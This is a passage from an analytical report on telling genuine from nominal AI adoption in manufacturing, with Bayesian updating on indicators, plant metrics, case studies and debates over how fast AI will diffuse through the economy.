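Suppose a forecaster thinks a plant is equally likely to be a nominal or a genuine adopter. If 95% of nominal adopters and 80% of genuine ones have no gain after a year, finding no gain raises the probability of nominal adoption only from 50% to 54%. Finding no gain after four years is more informative. If 95% of nominal adopters but only 30% of genuine ones still have no gain by then, the probability rises from 50% to 76%.

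Evidence of the work that integration requires can help much sooner:

| Evidence | Early integration | Nominal adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and layout | Some staff have new duties, or machines have moved | Nothing has changed on the shop floor |
| Training | Operators practise on the system during paid hours | A few managers attend a presentation |
| Data | Staff label images, repair sensors and correct records | The vendor demonstrates its own data |
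| Disruption | Stocks of unfinished goods rise, or old and new methods run together | Production continues as before |
| Later results | Some measures improve within a few years | No measure improves, or nobody records any |

Some of this evidence is easier to fake than the rest. A firm can record hours of training even if nobody learned anything, but it is unlikely to have 80 people clean data for a year just to impress an inspector. Disruption is ambiguous evidence, since stocks of unfinished goods also rise when a factory is badly run or a customer delays an order. Several of these signs on the same production line, shortly after AI was introduced there, would be much more convincing than any one of them.

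Reorganisation can also fail. A plant might retrain its operators and rearrange its lines, then find that the AI system makes poor decisions. The plant has tried to integrate AI, but a forecaster who counts it as a future success is assuming that every dip in productivity leads to a recovery.

Vendors can also use the J-curve to excuse any lack of gains, since they can always say the gains will come next year. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance which measure should improve and by when. In the US data, firms that used AI in 2017 had pulled ahead by 2021, so four years is a reasonable first guess for complex factory systems. Gains from a camera that inspects one part should appear much sooner.

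### Surveys and case studies of firms

The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, a private school in Beijing, surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese industrial firms in each of the first three quarters of 2026. In the third quarter, spending on AI grew but positive feedback from firms declined, according to Caixin's *AI投入扩大，正反馈却在下降* (2026). Higher production efficiency was still the most common aim, but more firms were also using AI for management decisions, customer service and innovation.

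Any large fall in average satisfaction probably came mostly from existing users becoming less satisfied. New users still in their early dip could also lower the average, but there were too few of them to lower it much. The Paper's *告别“硬件囤积”，深扎“系统集成”* (2026) reported that the adoption rate rose from 10% in the first quarter to only 10.4% in the second, which was about a third of the official rate. In a sample of 2,000 firms, that is eight more users. If 120 of the original 200 users were satisfied and none of the eight new ones were, the satisfied share would fall only from 60% to 58%. Caixin also describes the third quarter's increase as limited.

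Those users may have been disappointed or begun harder projects. The Paper reported that by the second quarter AI spending had shifted from hardware towards system integration, the kind of investment that precedes a recovery in the J-curve. In the first quarter, nearly 80% of firms without AI thought it didn't suit their business. If they are right, AI could work well for its current users and still spread slowly.

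Statistical studies of Chinese firms often measure something other than productivity. 姚 and 洪 (2026), in *人工智能与企业价值链重构的理论机制和实证检验*, found that AI use moved firms up the value chain, towards more valuable stages of production. They attributed this partly to lower costs and higher efficiency, and the effect was stronger in manufacturing and traditional industries. The result is encouraging, but it can't be used directly in a productivity forecast, because a firm can move into more valuable products without producing more per hour of work.

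Evidence from Europe is mixed. McElheran and colleagues note that earlier studies of firms in several countries reached contradictory results on short-term productivity. Some of the disagreement may arise because factories with AI usually also have good data and cloud software, and researchers who ignore these may attribute their benefits to AI. A survey by Germany's central bank found rapid growth in AI use, but Mackay reports that the bank's researchers still described systematic evidence from firms as scarce.

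*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the United Nations' International Labour Organization, covers experiments and new surveys from seven countries, including Denmark, Germany and the United States. It concludes that productivity gains are real but uneven and often unverified. Workers report saving a few per cent of their working hours. Saving 3% of a 40-hour week frees 72 minutes, which raises output only if the worker uses the time to produce something. In Denmark, researchers can link workers' answers to official records of pay and hours, which helps show whether the reported savings affect either. But pay is an imperfect measure of output, because the firm may keep the gain.

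Another ILO study, from September 2026, produced a much larger figure for China. Xinhua reported that the study found production efficiency had risen by 20% to 30% at some Chinese manufacturers after they adopted AI. *国际劳工组织首席经济学家答一财：中企AI应用更具战略性，引领商业模式变革* (陈, 2026) appears to describe the same research, in which the ILO and Renmin University of China interviewed 21 firms in depth and surveyed 1,591 workers. The firms ranged from a start-up with eight people to an insurance group with 270,000, and included financial and business services as well as manufacturers.

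Neither report explains how the researchers chose the 21 firms. Firms that had succeeded with AI may have been more willing to talk, and "some" manufacturers could mean two or three. If the sample included seven manufacturers, and three gained 25% while the other four gained nothing, the average gain would be 11%. That average would still apply only to the firms interviewed. The 25% figure shows that large gains may be possible, but not how common they are.

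Ekkehard Ernst, the study's lead author, told 陈 that most firms struggled to say how much productivity they had gained. They could measure single tasks quite precisely, such as the number of calls handled, but few had strict measures for teams or the whole company. At one insurer, for example, 300 customer service staff went from handling 6,000 cases a day to 15,000, or from 20 to 50 each. These figures don't include how many customers had to call back or what the system cost.

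Ernst believes that the largest gains will come when firms change their business models, and that more firms are considering this in China than in most countries. The study's two examples of firms approaching that stage are a recruitment company and an education company. Neither makes physical goods, so we can learn little from them about factories.

### Perceived and measured gains

People can be wrong about whether AI helps them even when they have just used it. Mackay describes a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI produced code quickly, but the developers lost the time this saved because they had to check and correct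 it.

The trial was small and AI tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% slowdown doesn't show how well current tools work. The gap between how much time developers think AI saves them and the measured effect is more likely to last, because it depends on people as well as software. Developers notice when a page of code appears in seconds, but they can easily miss the extra minutes they spend checking it over an afternoon.

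METR tried to repeat the experiment in early 2026, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Mackay puts the share at 30% to 50%. This makes new results hard to interpret, because the developers who refuse may benefit most. If five of ten developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other five save nothing, the average saving is 20%. If the first five refuse to take part, the trial will show no saving. The refusals also show that developers value the tools, though people can value a tool that slows them down, as the first trial showed.

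Estimates of time saved also depend on how the question is worded. At a German industry event in 2026, about 10% of the people in Mackay's workshop agreed that AI could reduce working time by 40%. When a participant suggested that "you can maybe do five days' work in three", which is the same reduction, most of them agreed. Mackay also surveyed professionals in manufacturing, medical devices and universities by email. Those who estimated a gain put it between 10% and 20%, but none had measured it.

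None of Mackay's respondents thought that companies would welcome full information about AI's use and effects. Managers who approved an expensive system may not want to know that it failed, and employees who finish a job in half the time may not want to tell their managers.

These examples mostly concern software and office work, where output is hard to count. Output is easier to measure in a factory, where machines already record how many parts they make and how long they stop. A plant manager's impression of an AI system may be as unreliable as a developer's, but someone can check it against the production log.

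Managers can't rely on memory in place of that log for long. Goldschlag argues that firms find it harder to judge AI's effects the longer they use it, because they make other investments at the same time. If a plant installs AI in 2024, buys new presses in 2025 and retrains its staff in 2026, a manager asked in 2027 will struggle to say which change reduced waste. Self-assessments are therefore most useful early on, when the gains may not yet have appeared.

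### Showcase results

Companies and governments often publish the results of their most successful AI projects. These results can show that a system works under certain conditions and is worth testing further, but not how often it works, because nobody publishes a comparable list of failures.

One such case report comes from JAKA, which claimed at a trade fair that its robot system had cut the time to handle a bin at a headlight factory from 105 seconds to 28. If the claim is right, the system can now handle 3.75 times as many bins an hour. But if the production line needs only one bin every two minutes, the slower version could already keep up, and the improvement would add nothing to the factory's output. The system would wait 92 seconds between bins instead of 15. The factory would gain only if the faster system could serve other lines too, and at 28 seconds a bin it could serve up to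 four lines in total.

JAKA also said that the time needed to deploy the system in a new setting had fallen from 12 months to 57 days (Xinhua, *Economic Watch*, 2026). This may matter more to a forecaster than the bin time because, if other factories confirmed it, it would suggest that the costly early period of adoption was getting shorter. A forecaster could check by recording when each new customer signed a contract and when the system reached its normal working speed.

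A trial at an industrial company in Hanoi is more useful because it reported several measures. According to the ILO, which supported the project, an AI vision system cut inspection time from 20 seconds to five and raised the accuracy of defect detection from 95% to 99%. If accuracy means the share of faulty parts that the system catches, the number missed falls from five in 100 to one. The time saved is modest by comparison. At 1,000 parts a day, it would be about four hours, or 0.1% of the working time in a plant with 500 people on eight-hour shifts. The main benefit would be better quality, which a measure of labour per part would not capture.

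Percentages can also exaggerate a change in a small activity. On Mount Tai, a power company uses AI to find 12 kinds of defect in drone photographs of its lines. An employee told Xinhua that inspection had become seven times as efficient and that the system had found 31 hazards that year. If inspection previously took 2% of the company's working hours, the improvement would free about 1.7% of its total hours. Finding the hazards may be worth more than the time saved, since a single one could have caused a power cut or a fire.

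Whole factories can be showcases too, such as the "lighthouse factories" that an international programme has selected as leaders in digital manufacturing. According to *报告显示：AI赋能工业发展正呈现四大态势* (李 and 邹, 2026), such companies now use AI to rebuild research, planning, production, quality control and logistics together rather than improving one step at a time. By the end of 2025, about 62% of the solutions at these factories used analytical AI and 23% used generative AI. If the description is accurate, they have reorganised around AI, which is the top step of the ladder. But the programme chose them because they were unusually advanced, so their results suggest what may be possible elsewhere rather than what is typical now.

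A forecaster can learn more from showcases by following them over time. If 50 factories announced large gains in 2024, a researcher could ask all 50 in 2027 whether the system still runs and whether the firm has installed it at other plants. Installation at many other plants would be good evidence that the system works, particularly if the firm paid for it itself. If most firms had stopped using their systems, the original figures would deserve little weight.

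### Measures to request from a plant

Four measures cover much of what AI could improve in a factory. Each needs a precise definition, because otherwise a plant can appear to improve without becoming more efficient.

| Measure | What to request | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Faulty parts that reach customers, per million delivered | The factory's own count may rise because a better camera finds more faults |
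| Downtime | Unplanned hours stopped, as a share of planned hours | Staff can record a breakdown as planned maintenance |
| Energy | Kilowatt-hours per tonne, in months with similar output | A busy factory uses less energy per tonne anyway |
| Labour | Hours per unit, including contractors and the vendor's staff | Moving workers to another company's payroll looks like a saving |

Defect rates are the easiest to misread. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 200 are faulty. Its old inspection finds 150, and the other 50 reach customers. A new AI camera finds 190, so the factory's recorded defect rate rises from 1.5% to 1.9%, while the number of faulty parts reaching customers falls from 50 to 10. An official who saw only the factory's internal count would conclude that the camera had made quality worse.

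The figures should begin at least a year before the AI arrived and include a similar production line without it. Suppose complaints fall from 20 a month to 12 on the AI line, and from 20 to 16 on the other. Something else, such as better raw materials, probably reduced complaints on both lines by four, so the AI's effect is about four complaints a month rather than eight. If staff also use what they learn from the AI to improve the second line, the comparison will understate the AI's benefit.

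A plant that is introducing AI line by line can strengthen the comparison by choosing the order at random. Otherwise the manager may start with the best line, where the staff are most capable, or with the worst, where there is most to gain. Random order has almost no downside if the plant intends to equip every line eventually.

A forecaster should also ask for the cost of the system, including data work, training and repairs. If AI saves a plant 2 million yuan a year in labour but needs 2.5 million yuan a year in outside support, the plant will use less labour per unit but lose money on the system. That might be acceptable in the first year, when staff are still learning, but an equally high support bill in the fourth year would be a bad sign.

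## Combining the indicators in a forecast

Plant records of defects and downtime come close to showing genuine integration, but few plants share them and gains can take years to appear. Adoption rates are available sooner and cover far more firms, but they are much easier to inflate. A forecaster therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence. The table uses the ladder's five steps, which are access (1), trial (2), regular use (3), integration (4) and reorganisation (5).

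| Evidence | Steps it can show | Delay | Cost of faking | Likely error | Coverage of the physical economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official returns and factory grades | 1–3 | Months to a year | Very low | Too high where officials have a target | Larger manufacturers and mines, few farms |
| Voluntary surveys | 1–3 | Weeks to months | Very low, but firms have little reason to lie | Either way | Wide but thin, often without farms |
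| Company reports and job advertisements | 1–2 | Up to a year | Low | Too high | Mostly large firms |
| Contracts and payments | 1–2, or 3 with renewals | Weeks to months | Moderate, or low with a subsidy | Too high for use, too low for AI built into machines | State firms, otherwise mostly office software |
| Usage logs and tokens | 3 | Days | Low when someone else pays | Too high for padded use, too low for AI that runs on site | Very little |
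| Equipment sales | 1 | Months to a year | High, unless subsidised | Too high, since many machines have no AI | Mainly electronics, car and metal factories |
| Electricity use of single machines | Whether a machine runs | Minutes to a month | Moderate | Either way, since other automation looks the same | Anywhere with a meter |
| Plant records of output and quality | 4–5 | One to four years | High | Too low early on, too high in showcases | Good, but for few plants |
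| Visits to randomly chosen plants | 1–5 | Months | High | Small | Any sector, at a price |

Costa faced a similar problem with four sets of figures on how many businesses use OpenAI and Anthropic. Two widely cited surveys came from venture capital firms, one of which had invested in Anthropic and the other in OpenAI. Costa reported the range and noted the direction in which each publisher's interests might bias its figure. Different definitions explained part of the disagreement, and the rest was in the direction one would expect from the publishers' investments. A forecaster can treat figures from a ministry with a target the same way, but still needs to decide how much each figure should change the estimate.

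### Updating on several signs

No statistic measures genuine integration directly, so a forecaster can treat it as unknown and each indicator as a noisy sign of it. The weight of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign under one hypothesis divided by the probability of seeing it under the other. The forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the odds, multiplying the odds from before the sign was seen by this ratio.

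Suppose the share of a province's factories that report AI rises from 25% to 35% in two years. Either most of the reported adopters have genuinely integrated AI, or most have adopted it only nominally. A forecaster who starts with even odds then finds four things, with invented probabilities:

| Finding | If mostly genuine | If mostly nominal | Likelihood ratio for nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported rate rises | 90% | 90% | 1 |
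| Renewals stay flat | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| Suppliers' service sales stay flat | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Defects and downtime don't improve at sampled plants | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |

The likelihood ratios multiply to 7.5, which raises the probability that adoption is mostly nominal from 50% to 88%. The flat renewals alone would have raised it to only 71%. The rise in the reported rate doesn't change the probability, because that rise was equally likely under both hypotheses.

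If renewals, service sales and plant measures had all improved, the same probabilities would give ratios of 2.8, 1.5 and 4 in favour of genuine adoption, making its probability 94%. Better plant measures are much stronger evidence than flat ones because nominal adopters seldom improve, while genuine adopters often have an early dip. Researchers could replace the invented numbers by visiting plants and recording, for example, how many genuine and nominal adopters renewed their contracts.

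### When two signs share a source

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent given each hypothesis. Suppose a ministry reports a high adoption rate, and many companies in the province describe their AI in annual reports. Each indicator is twice as likely if adoption is mostly genuine as it is otherwise. Starting from even odds, two independent indicators would raise the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But if the companies repeated what they had told the ministry, their claims would add no evidence and the probability would be 67%.

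Partial overlap gives a result in between. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the companies' claims were, given that the ministry had already reported a high rate. If they were 95% likely if adoption is genuine and 80% likely if it is nominal, the second ratio is only 1.2 and the probability is 70%.

News coverage can make one figure look like several. In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported that AI use among "major manufacturing enterprises" had passed 30%. A day later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) gave the same figure as an adoption rate for above-scale manufacturers. Both articles relied on state media reports of remarks by one MIIT official, Wei Wei. MIIT's chief engineer had also given "over 30%" in July, so the December articles add little new information for a forecaster.

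In November, Xinhua reported in Korean that more than a third of major manufacturers had adopted AI in key scenarios. This appears to be the key-scenario rate that China's statistics bureau cited in October, restated as a share of large firms. The three articles therefore contain at most two statistics, and both may be based on firms' own assessments.

Indicators can also be correlated when none is copied from another. A subsidy, for example, can raise reported adoption, software purchases and robot sales in the same month. A forecaster would then learn more by adding one indicator that the subsidy doesn't affect than by adding a fourth that it does.

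### The order in which evidence should appear

A plant that genuinely integrates AI usually buys a system, installs it, uses it regularly, reorganises work around it and then produces more or better goods. Delays between these stages can mislead an observer. In *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) studied technologies that many firms acquire but few deploy. They called the difference between cumulative purchases and cumulative deployments the assimilation gap. They measured it for three kinds of software and found a very pronounced gap for tools that help engineers design programs. They advised researchers to record both when firms buy a technology and when they deploy it.

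A gap between purchases and deployment doesn't prove that the purchases were for show. Suppose 10 plants in a district have bought AI by the end of the first year, 30 by the second, 60 by the third and 80 by the fourth. If every plant deploys its system a year after buying it, the gap is 20 plants in the second year, 30 in the third and 20 in the fourth. If only a third of plants ever deploy, also after a year, the gap is 27, then 50, then 60. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the second year, but by the fourth the gap is three times as large if most plants never deploy.

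The stage at which the evidence stops suggests what went wrong:

| Break in the sequence | Likely meaning | Other explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase without installation | The firm bought for a subsidy or an official | The supplier has a backlog |
| Installation without regular use | The system is a showpiece, or staff rejected it | Orders are weak and the whole line is idle |
| Regular use without reorganisation | The AI helps with one task | Some integrated systems, such as inspection cameras, need little reorganisation |
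| Reorganisation without better output | The plant is in an early dip, or the project failed | Demand fell |
| Better output without the earlier stages | Something other than AI caused the gain | The AI came inside a new machine |

### An illustration: Chinese manufacturing in late 2026

The example below uses the method to estimate the share of above-scale Chinese manufacturers with genuine AI integration. Several of the inputs are judgements, so the result is not a measurement.

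One route starts from the official rate:

1. MIIT's "over 30%" becomes 31%.
2. If 95% of firms that use AI report it and 10% of the others do too, about 25% of manufacturers use some AI.
3. If 40% of those users have integrated AI into production, the share with genuine integration is 10%.

The 40% figure is the weakest input. Only 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, but that figure covers services as well as manufacturing. Chinese manufacturers seem to rely mostly on AI other than large models, which makes use on the production line more likely, though many of those systems may make little difference.

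The other estimate starts from the Cheung Kong business school's survey, in which 10.4% of industrial firms said they used AI. Firms had less reason to exaggerate to a private school, so this estimate includes no correction for false reports. Multiplying by the same 40% gives 4%. The midpoint of the two estimates is 7%.

| Changed assumption | From the official rate | From the survey | Midpoint |
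|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| No firm without AI reports it | 13% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% of firms without AI report it | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Only 70% of firms with AI report it | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% of users have integrated AI | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| 60% of users have integrated AI | 15% | 6% | 11% |

A reasonable range is 2% to 17%. The low end comes from taking the survey rate and assuming that 20% of users have integrated AI. The high end comes from taking the official rate and assuming that 60% of users have integrated AI and that only 5% of firms without AI report using it.

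Two other figures help to check the range. 马 and 汪 report that 69.5% of firms had digitalised production by the first half of 2026. A plant can hardly integrate AI without digital data from its production line, so genuine integration must be well below the NDRC's 80%. In the Hefei survey, 44% of manufacturers reported cost savings from AI. Hefei isn't typical, but this result is a reason to leave perhaps a one-in-ten chance that the national share is above 17%.

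If the share is 7% and nearly all of those firms report their AI, the false-positive rate for genuine integration is about 26%.

For a growth forecast, the share of output matters more. If firms with genuine integration are three times as large as the others, they produce 18% of output. If a third of that passes through AI-run processes, those processes handle 6% of all output. A 10% productivity gain in them would raise overall manufacturing productivity by 0.6%, which is too small to detect in China's growth statistics.

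### Existing indices and forecasts

A forecast of "AI adoption" means little unless it names a data source. Allen's Federal Reserve note cites a review by Crane, Green and Soto of 16 surveys, in which estimates of work-related adoption in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

Some indices use suppliers' records instead of reported adoption. Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, which was 63.4% in Singapore and 48.6% in Norway in March 2026. It bases the estimate on usage data from its own products and adjusts for devices, internet access and population. Firms can't raise this figure just by saying they use AI, but pointless queries made to meet a quota could raise it. The measure also counts only people, so it omits AI that operates without a user, such as in driverless trucks.

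*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) dates adoption from when a listed company first took up OpenAI's product for large organisations. Companies with more accumulated research spending per employee were more likely to adopt, even when the analysis excluded technology and research-heavy firms. The dates are probably accurate, but they show when a company got access, not when AI changed its work.

Academic studies, too, often record only whether a firm has adopted AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists several that do. One of them used a language model to look for signs of adoption in the text of more than 1.1 million websites. This method covers small firms that no survey reaches, but it depends on what firms choose to publish.

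*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a better design, in which a panel of 339 experts is asked each month for forecasts precise enough to prove wrong. One question is about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on that question, the experts forecast 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Traders in the market gave a 38% chance that the share would be between 5% and 10% in 2027.

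The question measures depth of use instead of counting adopters. It names a St. Louis Fed study as its source and lets an expert panel choose a similar study if necessary. But it covers only generative AI, so it leaves out most industrial AI.

The three forecasters who answered a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus (2025) expected 75.4% of business leaders to describe their use of AI as "mature" in 2029. This indicator is much easier to corrupt, because "mature" has no fixed meaning and a business leader loses nothing by calling a project mature.

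### Writing questions that a target cannot corrupt

A forecasting question about AI adoption should quote the survey's exact wording and state what happens if that wording changes. For example, it could specify that the last result under the old wording decides the outcome. Suppose a question had asked whether the US Census Bureau's adoption rate would exceed 15% by the end of 2025. The Bureau broadened its wording that November, which lifted the rate to 17%, so the answer would have become "yes" even though few firms had changed what they did.

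A forecasting question can use the median of three measures from organisations with different interests. Suppose a ministry reports genuine integration at 35%, a university survey gives 9% and an audit gives 11%. If the ministry raised its figure to 60%, the median would stay at 11%, while the average would rise from 18% to 27%. The median doesn't protect the result if two of the sources rely on the same returns.

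**Random audits.** A question about China might read:

*Auditors will draw 200 above-scale manufacturers at random from five named provinces in November 2028. In what share of them will at least one production process have acted on an AI system's output on 20 of the previous 30 working days, with records showing that output, cost, quality or staffing changed when the system last stopped?*

If the true share were 7%, 200 visits would usually give a result between about 3% and 11%. That range is too wide to show whether the share is above 8%, so the question should ask for a range of probabilities instead of a yes or no. With 800 visits, the result would usually be between 5% and 9%. Chinese authorities might refuse access, so the question also needs a fallback, such as suppliers' records of paid service hours at the same plants.

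Spare-part orders, overrides of AI schedules and the share of parts that a camera rejects are useful partly because no official's promotion depends on them. That could change if a forecast became well known. To guard against this, the question's author could publish a list of ten measures and pick two at random after forecasting closes. Anyone trying to manipulate the result would then have to distort most of the list.

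### Signs of transformative deployment

Economists at the AI company Anthropic have estimated the effects of different speeds of change by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers search for other jobs. The table combines figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) with growth rates from *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy.

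| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Annual growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | 2.4% | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% larger | 15.4% | Nearly 12% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the modest scenario as hard to see in economic statistics and similar in impact to the internet. The Bennett School article compares the extreme scenario to China's growth over a quarter of a century. It also criticizes most economic studies of AI for concentrating on productivity and seldom examining what people will want from AI. A factory that can make twice as many washing machines adds little to growth if nobody buys them.

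These scenarios concern cognitive work, so a country could reach the substantial scenario while its foundries changed little. Transformative deployment in the physical economy would require output per hour to grow several percentage points a year faster than before, in several industries and for several years. Tax revenue, freight and electricity use should broadly agree with the official figures. The gains would also have to appear at ordinary plants, including those that received no award or subsidy.

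Forecasters can check a growth forecast by calculating how fast adoption would have to spread. If AI raises productivity by 20% in plants that integrate it, then for AI to add three percentage points to a sector's annual growth, plants producing another 15% of the sector's output would have to integrate it each year. In the Chinese illustration, the total so far is about 6% of output.

### Decades of diffusion or faster adoption

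In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring change slowly. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity, but Narayanan writes in his slides on the essay that AI's transformative effects will come "over decades". *Lab vs. Life* summarises the four stages in their argument: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Better AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the last.

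In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. They also argue that AI often improves parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while the bottleneck lies elsewhere. For example, a steelworks limited by the size of its furnace would gain little from a better schedule.

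The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the opposing case that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that AI is easy to fit into existing work because people can consult it as they would a colleague. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed its own adoption, because once AI can automate AI research, it should become capable enough to help remove other obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

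The two sides disagree about how much AI is used now, as well as about the future. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Both figures are old, but they show how much the apparent speed of diffusion depends on which use a survey counts.

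There is more agreement about the conditions for rapid change. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), authors from both sides expected gradual diffusion until "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply). They agreed that the world would not be normal if such AI were deployed within a decade. Three authors on the fast side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the slow view "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, thinks the whole process could take a century.

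Slow adoption today therefore can't settle the dispute, because both sides predicted it. A fall in the time and labour needed for each installation would be more informative. Suppose a sector has 50,000 plants and enough engineers to install AI in 1,000 of them at once. Equipping the whole sector would take 50 years if each installation took a year, but about eight years if each took 57 days, the figure the robot maker JAKA gave for its own system. The shorter time would matter less if plants had to wait for old machines to wear out before installing AI.

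The slow view fits the evidence better so far for factories and mines. Even the AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry has more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit plants, though it expects AI to help overcome them. A forecaster can test that expectation by recording how many weeks and engineers' hours successive installations take at ordinary plants, and how many systems are still running a year later.
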